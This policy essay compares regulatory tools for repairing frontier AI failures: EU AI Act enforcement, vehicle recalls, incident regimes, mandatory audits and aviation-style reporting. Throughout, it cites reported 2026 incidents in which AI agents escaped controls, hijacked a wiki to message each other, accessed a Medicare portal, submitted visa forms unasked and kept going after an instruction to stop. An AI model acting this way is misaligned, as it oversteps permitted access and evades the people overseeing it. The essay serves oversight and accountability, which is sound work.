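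### Stronger powers over high-risk systems

The Act gives regulators more precise tools for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in machines.

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Main enforcer | The Commission, through its AI Office | National market surveillance authorities |
| Developer's own duty to repair | Reduce systemic risks; report possible corrective measures (Article 55) | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to think breaks the rules (Article 20) |
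| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure (Article 73) |
| Preserving evidence | No specific rule | Developer must investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that hides the cause before it informs the authority (Article 73) |
| Time to repair after an order | None stated (Article 93) | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days (Article 79) |
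| If the developer does not comply | Fine (Article 101) | The authority can ban, withdraw or recall the system itself (Article 79), and fines also apply |

The rules in the high-risk column come close to the full cycle of report, order, deadline and escalation, but they are the ones the EU has postponed. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside regulated products.

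Even then, they may not cover the kind of AI that caused the trouble in 2026. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of the job its provider intends it to do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent sold for general office work could fill in a visa form without falling into any of the listed categories.

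The AI Office has stronger powers over some of these agents. Mondaq reports that when the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Office supervises both and can inspect the company's premises and interview people. Inspectors could use those powers to look at internal logs.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in the last week of August, probably on the 24th. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on the 26th.

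In its requests, the AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. As described, the questions were about general practices, and none required a company to repair a particular failure.

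The letters were a mild first enforcement step under the AI Act. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine only after that.

Companies were already giving the Commission some information. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about their July incidents before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. OpenAI later filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay. Commission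 spokesman Thomas Regnier did say that such reports have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take.

By September the Commission was speaking more sharply. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their models under control and reminded them that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' accounts.

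In October the inquiry narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

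On 6 November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A duty to report does not help much in those cases, because a company cannot report an incident it does not know about.

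The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It has not announced a corrective order or a fine.

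The law also gives reason for caution. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in October argued that this puts the incidents out of reach. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives some support to that reading because it requires developers to reduce risks that include those from a model's development. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argues that the exemption does not cover the Hugging Face attack because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

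That answer seems sound for released models, but it does not help with the unreleased model that filled in the visa forms or the internal agent that got into the Medicare portal. Even if the Act covers them, a recall would not work, because they were never on the market. The regulator would instead need to issue an order about how the developer runs its tests.

### How a vehicle recall works

The United States has no federal product-safety regulator for general-purpose AI, but it has had one for cars since the 1960s, and AI now drives some cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when something goes wrong. A regulator of AI models would be in roughly the same position.

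A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must inform NHTSA within five working days and normally write to the owners within 60 days. It must provide a free remedy by repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding the price. If it chooses repair but has not repaired the vehicle adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the law presumes that the repair has taken too long, and the manufacturer then owes the owner a replacement or a refund. The manufacturer also sends NHTSA quarterly reports on how many vehicles it has repaired.

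If NHTSA suspects a defect and the manufacturer disagrees, the agency investigates, asks for a recall, publishes an initial decision, holds a public meeting and only then issues an order. The manufacturer can fight the order in court. Cases rarely get that far, because manufacturers usually recall the product "voluntarily" once an order looks likely.

NHTSA can also open a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy worked. Neither CISA's catalog of software flaws nor the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has an equivalent, although the Commission could presumably evaluate a model again.

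### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The defect listed in its filing was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing the system. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. It sent the cars an over-the-air software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering away from a motorway, and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

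In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, having received reports of crashes in updated cars and found concerns in its own early tests of the remedy. In May it put the number of these crashes at 20. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The query was still open in late 2025.

Twenty crashes among two million cars are not enough to show that the update failed. NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after the update for the same kind of driving. But the case does show that the completion rate, the share of cars repaired, is not very informative for software. It is a sensible measure of progress in a traditional recall, where a third of the cars may go unrepaired because their owners never visit a garage. An over-the-air update reaches almost every car within weeks, and for a hosted AI model the rate would be 100% on the first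 day, whether or not the repair worked.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In September 2025, one of them illegally drove around a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped with its lights flashing, a signal that children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

The Austin school district, whose buses have cameras that record passing traffic, had counted 19 such violations by 20 November. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. According to the filing, all of them had already received corrected software by 17 November.

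By late January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, at least five of them after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, opened its own inquiry while NHTSA's remained open.

The update may have helped. Waymo's cars committed 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. They committed five more in the next nine weeks, which is a little under one a week if we exclude the three weeks that were mostly holiday. With numbers this small, the difference could be luck, and the number of Waymo cars near schools may also have changed. But the cars were still passing stopped buses, and each instance is a violation under the law.

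Other Waymo recalls have gone better. In May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers, again months after it had updated the software. NHTSA closed its investigation of the problem in July.

In both cases, the recall mostly put on record a repair that Waymo had already made. That record still had some value because it gave the public a description of the fault, the number of vehicles, the date of the fix, and a way to show that the fix was incomplete. But NHTSA also had a witness on every bus, and most AI regulators will lack such witnesses. For example, nobody knew that an AI had written the Philadelphia tip until Anthropic said so.

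### Ortega's incident regime

Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has designed an incident regime for the US. The design, set out in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrows from aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens. It covers only threats that could kill thousands of people, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack on infrastructure or the loss of control of an AI system.

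Before releasing a model, the developer has to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. For instance, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a person without security training to find and exploit software flaws, and support this with an experiment that compares novices who use the model with novices who do not. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer had said that the model could not help plan an attack on an electricity substation, and somebody uses it to plan one, the developer has to report this even if the attack never takes place.

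This definition improves on the AI Act's, which depends on harm. Control near-misses would count, as they do in nuclear power, where an operator must report a fault in a backup safety system even if it never needed the backup. A developer would also have less room to argue about whether an event is reportable, since it need only compare the event with its own written claims.

That creates an incentive to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the vagueness the definition was meant to remove, and Ortega does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" one.

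After discovering an incident, the developer would have at most 24 hours to notify a government agency, which would coordinate emergency containment if necessary. The agency could then investigate the root cause, with access to the developer's documents and extensive access to the model, including some of its inner workings. Finally, it could require "all relevant AI providers" to improve their safety and security procedures.

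The last power goes further than a vehicle recall because it applies to companies that have not yet had an incident. If one developer's model bypasses a safeguard that four companies use, the agency could act before the other three have a failure. The power covers procedures as well as products, so an order to cut test models off from the internet would fit Ortega's scheme much better than it would fit a recall.

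As written, though, the regime covers only publicly released models. Ortega notes that developers could write national security cases for internal use too, an extension that looks essential after the Medicare and visa cases. The 24-hour period also starts only on discovery, and the proposal does not specify how hard a developer must look.

### Orders tend to come late

Critics of this approach can say that a regulator has to prove its case first, and that by then the developer may have replaced the AI model. NHTSA took 28 months from opening its Autopilot investigation to the recall. Nuclear regulation, which Ortega offers as an example to follow, has sometimes been even slower. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant led to new fire-safety rules in 1980. About four months after the Hugging Face attack, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and it could issue an order only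 at the end of a longer process.

Supporters can fairly reply that the threat of an order works sooner than an order does. Tesla and Waymo both acted without waiting for one, and Waymo updated its software within weeks of NHTSA opening its investigation. But the threat depends on the company believing that the regulator will carry it out. Companies have less reason to believe this of the AI Office, which has only sent some letters, than of NHTSA, which has decades of recalls behind it.

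A regulator can also act faster if it does not need to find the cause of a failure before restricting the product, as is the case in aviation. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second crash and well before the investigation had finished. The planes stayed grounded for 20 months, until the regulator had approved the changes. The delay cost Boeing money, which gave it a strong reason to fix the fault quickly. In a vehicle recall, the product usually stays on the road while the regulator and the manufacturer argue.

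For AI, an equivalent might be an order to switch off one capability, such as submitting forms, until the developer shows that the model can be trusted with it. Article 93 probably covers such an order, since it allows the Commission to restrict a model. When a regulator grounds one type of aircraft, airlines still have others, but thousands of businesses may have built their products on a single AI model, and some might fail if a regulator restricted it over a false alarm. Keeping the first restriction short, and renewing it only if the regulator has better evidence, would limit that damage.

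### Whether a recall needs a known defect

Another objection is that a recall requires an identifiable defect, such as a cracked wheel or a faulty line of code, and AI failures often do not have one. For example, nobody can identify the part of Claude that made it press "submit".

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's drafters assumed a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and fairly stable risks afterwards. Agents don't fit this assumption well, because what they do depends on the tools they use and the people they deal with. Their example is a Claude agent that ran an office vending machine for Anthropic and lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. With improved models and better oversight, it did much better at Anthropic's office. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. A regulator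 that had inspected it at Anthropic might have concluded that the fault was fixed.

US vehicle law has dealt with part of this problem. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered a case about wheels that kept breaking on General Motors pickup trucks. It held that a significant number of failures in ordinary use could be enough to prove a defect, even if the government did not identify an engineering or manufacturing fault. The recent recalls similarly describe defects in ways that don't depend on knowing which part of the software is to blame. Tesla's defect was that drivers could misuse the system too easily, and Waymo's was that the cars passed stopped school buses.

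So a regulator could order a developer to repair an AI failure by naming the behaviour and leaving the developer to find the cause. This works best when the behaviour is easy to recognise. Everyone can agree that a car has passed a stopped school bus, and nearly everyone could agree that a model has submitted a form after an instruction to stop. "Recklessness", one of Anthropic's explanations for its models' attacks, is much harder to write into an order, because the company and the regulator could disagree about almost every example.

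But the narrower the order, the easier it is to satisfy without repairing much. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to stop its model from submitting web forms without being asked, Anthropic could comply by blocking the "submit" button, and the model might be just as ready to send an email or make a payment that nobody had asked for. The regulator would then need either a new order after each new kind of incident or a test broad enough to detect the model's general tendency to act without being asked.

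## Independent audits that the developer must answer

Few regulators could write such a test themselves, because most people who know how to trigger a model's failures work for the developers or for a few small testing groups. Supporters of independent audits therefore want the state to require developers to undergo an audit and act on the result, while qualified outsiders look for failures and check the repairs.

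An auditor inside the company can also examine models that are not on sale. In the Medicare case, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have asked in June who was reading the agent's logs.

Audits can also change faster than laws. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. California first responded to this problem with SB 53, a 2025 law that relies on the largest developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and has government bodies check their claims. A compulsory audit would add outside experts to that check, who could update their tests whenever the models changed. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

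### What turns an opinion into a repair

An audit regime needs several parts to prevent a developer from reading a report and changing nothing. The auditor needs access to models, logs and staff that the developer did not select for the audit. Each finding must be in writing and specific enough that someone uninvolved in the audit could later check whether the failure still exists. For example, a finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 submits forms after an instruction to stop could eventually be closed, whereas "the company should improve its oversight" is too vague ever to close.

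The finding also needs a due date and a named owner with the authority to change the product. On the due date, someone other than the owner has to repeat the test. If the failure is still there, the company has to lose something it values, such as permission to release its next model.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a procedure with all of these parts, but no developer has tried it. It addresses a narrow problem. AI now writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the staff who approve that code may no longer understand it. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, human reviewers were leaving fewer comments on changes with detectable AI use. By June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines on these changes had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level.

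In a comprehension audit, an outside auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the way the company trains a model. On short notice, the people responsible must explain the work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without AI supplying the answers. The auditor then grades them and writes a report that backs each conclusion with evidence. The people audited can ask for corrections before the report becomes final.

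A conditional pass means the gap is in a less important part of the work. The responsible manager must get it repaired by a deadline. When the manager reports that the repair is complete, the auditors hold a follow-up that covers only the repair.

After a failure, the owner is an executive. The company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work until the auditors have verified the repair. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If the company misses the deadline for the meeting, the work goes on hold as if it had failed, so the company gains nothing by stalling.

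The best feature of this design is that the pause starts as soon as the auditor reports a problem. The developer loses time from then on, so it has a reason to finish the repair early. If only missed deadlines were punished, the developer could keep selling the product until the last day and then argue about whether it had complied.

The same steps could apply to a failure in a model. If an auditor had caught Haiku submitting forms too early, the executive in charge of Haiku would have been accountable for the finding, and the model would have stopped submitting forms until it passed a new test. The follow-up would be harder because people dispute whether any test can show that a model has lost a habit, whereas an engineer can show in conversation that she now understands a program.

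The proposal is less firm about enforcement. It sets no standard deadline in days and leaves the details of the company's response to its own safety framework. The company's engineering and research leaders enforce the pause, and the auditors only monitor it. A regulator could serve as the review board if a law required the audits, but the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would not require the company to stop anything.

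They also calculate how many audits a company would need. If a share *p* of the work would fail an audit, and the auditors choose which work to check at random, the chance that *n* audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 99% chance takes 17 audits when a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 when only 5% would.

Random audits therefore suit widespread problems. If one piece of work in a thousand were faulty, 17 audits would have less than a 2% chance of finding a faulty one. An auditor sampling a few dozen transcripts would almost certainly have missed the cases that Anthropic's much larger search found. To find such rare failures, auditors need to search where they expect problems, which takes more access and more skill.

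### What Illinois and California require

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states on paper, with SB 315 requiring annual audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the law with those of California and New York as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws require companies to disclose what they do but don't usually set deadlines for repairs. If SB 315 follows this pattern, an auditor could report the same failure in 2028 and 2029 without the developer having missed a deadline.

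An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 instead regulate who may call themselves an auditor.

One of them, SB 813, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for choosing them, including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, and procedures for suspending those that fall short. But under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

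A developer that volunteers for an audit might gain some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise. This much stronger protection would have attracted more companies to audits, but it would also have made a lenient auditor very valuable to them.

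The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. The auditor must give the company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the rules. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the Attorney General. Neither law penalizes a developer for ignoring an auditor's findings.

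Newsom's executive order of 18 September told the agency to implement both laws faster. According to Random Lengths News, it also asked for expert advice on stronger measures, including auditors stationed in developers' offices and outside checks of the safety plans that companies file with the state. The order instructs state officials and does not require developers to repair anything.

### The guide that the order called for

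The experts had two months to make their recommendations. The state released them on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the comprehension-audit proposal, was one of the four outside advisers.

The guide, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes replacing the voluntary system with a compulsory one in which the state sets baseline standards for safety and security. Licensed auditors would turn those standards into tests and have enough access to models to assess them continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. Under AB 1405, by contrast, the report goes to the company.

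Under the guide, state officials could also order a developer to shut down a model at once, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control over the model. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift it once the danger had passed.

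This kind of shutdown power does little to get ordinary findings fixed, such as a model that submits forms too early. The recommendations highlighted by the governor's office don't call for a named owner or a repair date for such failures. The regulator would know about the failure, which is an improvement, but would still need the power to order a repair.

None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that in late November Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. They were not due back until 7 December, so they would have little more than two weeks to pass it.

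| Measure | Must the developer undergo an audit? | Must it repair what the audit finds? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No such duty known | No date known |
| California SB 813 | No | No | No date |
| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | No | No date |
| Newsom's order of September 2026 | No; it instructs state agencies | No | No date |
| California's expert guide (not law) | Yes, continuously | Only an emergency shutdown power stands out | No date for ordinary findings |
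| Comprehension audits (proposal) | Only if a company or a law adopts them | Yes, or releases stay on hold | A date in each report |

### A month to answer in the European Union

The European Union already makes some technology companies answer their auditors. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37 entitles the auditors to access the company's data and premises and to get answers from its staff. If their opinion is not fully positive, the auditors must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for carrying them out.

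The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report". For each recommendation, it must either explain how it will comply or justify its refusal and describe any alternative it has chosen. It must publish the audit and this report within three months of receiving the audit.

A platform must answer the audit within one month, but it can do so by explaining why it won't do what the auditor asked. This requirement is weaker than a deadline for repairs but stronger than anything in the two California laws, because the company has to take a public position on each finding. An AI regulator could copy the rule fairly easily. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had a month to state when it would retrain its models, a date it did not give in its October report.

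The first audits came out in late 2024 and found breaches at many of the platforms. The overall grades were not very informative, because under the European Commission's audit rules a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with one minor breach could therefore get the same grade as a platform with a dozen serious breaches. The findings on each obligation were more useful, since readers could compare them with the platform's answer.

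Two other weaknesses would probably carry over to AI. The Act's broadest duties, such as reducing "systemic risks" to society, have no agreed measures of success, so auditors often relied on benchmarks supplied by the platforms themselves. Some auditors also declined, for a sensible legal reason, to reach a conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the most disputed subjects.

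Each audit covers largely the same duties as the last, so the next year's audit serves as a follow-up test. This test is slow, since a company that promises a repair in December may not receive another auditor's verdict until the following autumn.

The Commission has set the firmest deadlines. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to data. It gave X 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to produce a plan for fixing the other two problems. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit, so the audits did not prompt it, though they may have added to the evidence.

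### New York's hiring tools

New York City has tried compulsory audits with much less supervision. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit each year for employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

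The law requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool without repairing it. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

Few employers published audit reports or the notices that tell applicants about the tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

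The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with bad results also has a motive not to publish them, since fines start at no more than $500 and a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue.

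The city did little to find out, relying instead on complaints. It received two in the law's first two years, according to a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller. The comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies that city officials had already checked and found at least 17 likely violations, where the officials had found one.

A law on frontier AI would avoid part of this problem. Frontier developers are few and well known, so a regulator could publish a list of the companies that must be audited and notice immediately if an audit was missing. But the same doubt could arise about what is covered within each company if the developer decided which models and internal tests the auditor may examine. Most of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were in testing or internal use, which a developer would have good reason to call out of scope.

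### Who pays the auditor

Even a complete audit law might produce lenient audits, because the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many failures may not get the next contract. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues.

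METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that an auditor's dependence on the developer can go beyond fees. The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits for free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Even if METR did excellent work, OpenAI could have made it much harder by refusing to provide the credits.

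SB 813 partly addresses this objection. It lets an auditor accept the market rate from the company it assesses but bars it from agreeing to a fee that depends on the result. The auditor may still hope for repeat business, so the experts' guide suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors to developers.

Good evidence from another industry supports assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants there. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less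 likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from assignment alone. Measurements of chimney smoke are also easier to repeat than measurements of an AI model. Still, the result suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who hires them. A law could similarly address METR's problem by requiring developers to supply access and computing as part of the audit, so that they could not withdraw either at will.

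### Standards and supply

Business groups object that there is no agreement on what makes a good AI audit. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators AB 1405 was "premature" for this reason. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The bill's author accepted an amendment that requires auditors to document their claims about how well their methods work.

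The European auditors' borrowed benchmarks support this objection. An earlier version of SB 813 might have addressed it better. According to another California Assembly analysis, that version would have had a new commission write minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for companies that go further. Under the final law, the agency is to consider existing standards and consult working groups when it sets the criteria for auditors. The expert guide returns to the idea that the state should write the baseline itself.

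But an auditor can be useful without a complete standard. In many of the failures of 2026, models broke limits that the developers themselves had set, and an auditor needs no theory of what makes AI safe to check whether a company's models follow its instructions. Companies might respond by setting fewer limits, which is a good reason for the state to add some of its own.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and that most of them depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its income. Bodkin and colleagues hope that demand will bring more auditors into the field, and a legal duty would create that demand. Illinois will need auditors in 2028, the same year California's criteria for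 choosing them are due.

Many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and otherwise relies on a general rule against conflicts of interest. The looser rule keeps more people available, but it lets an auditor join the company within days of finishing the audit, unless the job talks began during it.

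The state needs staff as well. Officials estimated that running the 2025 version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That covers overseeing the auditors but not the audits themselves. If each developer had 17 audits a quarter, as in Bodkin and colleagues' example, five developers would need 340 a year, each led by someone who understands the work about as well as the people who did it.

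## Reporting first, with protection from punishment

It would take years to train enough auditors for that, but developers already hold most of the evidence in their own logs. A regulator can list and repair only the failures it hears about, so some people would start by encouraging developers to report them. They argue that if every report might lead to a fine or a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will advise it to write less down, search its old logs less thoroughly, and disclose only what outsiders are about to find. They would therefore give a company that reports promptly some protection from punishment for what it reports.

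They usually point to aviation, where this arrangement has lasted for half a century.

### Aviation's reporting system

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

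The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tried to collect reports of such near-misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the sender for details. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender as a receipt, and put the anonymous version in a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, but it cannot order them to do so.

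Under this protection, the FAA waives only the fine or suspension. It can still investigate using other evidence and put a violation on the person's record, and the protection does not prevent passengers from suing an airline. To qualify, the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned, or should have learned, of it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

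The system produces roughly 100,000 reports a year. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents and made it an offence not to. The law also kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported within 72 hours. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation-safety group called the Global Aviation Information Network, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. That increase is too large to be chance, but the law introduced the duty and the protection together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

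It is harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The reports also cannot measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. There is therefore good evidence that the aviation model encourages candour, but only suggestive evidence that it improves safety.

### From pilots to AI developers

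In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) set out the choices that anyone copying such a system has to make. They reviewed the research literature and nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Their framework has seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

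The aviation system is designed for learning. It accepts voluntary reports from individuals, including reports of near-misses, hides the reporter's identity, and ends by issuing an alert. Several of these design choices would be hard to apply to AI.

Anonymity is the hardest protection to copy from aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but there are only a few frontier developers. If an anonymous report described an agent that had filled in 20 visa applications, the State Department could identify the company with a few phone calls. A reporting system for AI would have to protect developers by limiting what the government does with a report, because it could not hide who sent it.

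The aviation system also protects individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. Without that protection, a pilot who reports a mistake could lose their career, whereas a large developer can treat a fine as a cost of business. An engineer who notices something odd in the logs is a closer equivalent to the pilot. A confidential channel would let engineers tell a regulator about a failure before management had decided whether to disclose it.

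Choosing who receives the reports is easier. NIST's centre for advanced AI tests models and cannot fine anyone, so it could receive them, as NASA does in aviation. A regulator would then see what had gone wrong without knowing everything about who was to blame. But the regulator could hardly keep a list of known failures, each with a named owner and a repair deadline, without learning which company had the problem, so the separation between recipient and regulator could not be as strict as in aviation.

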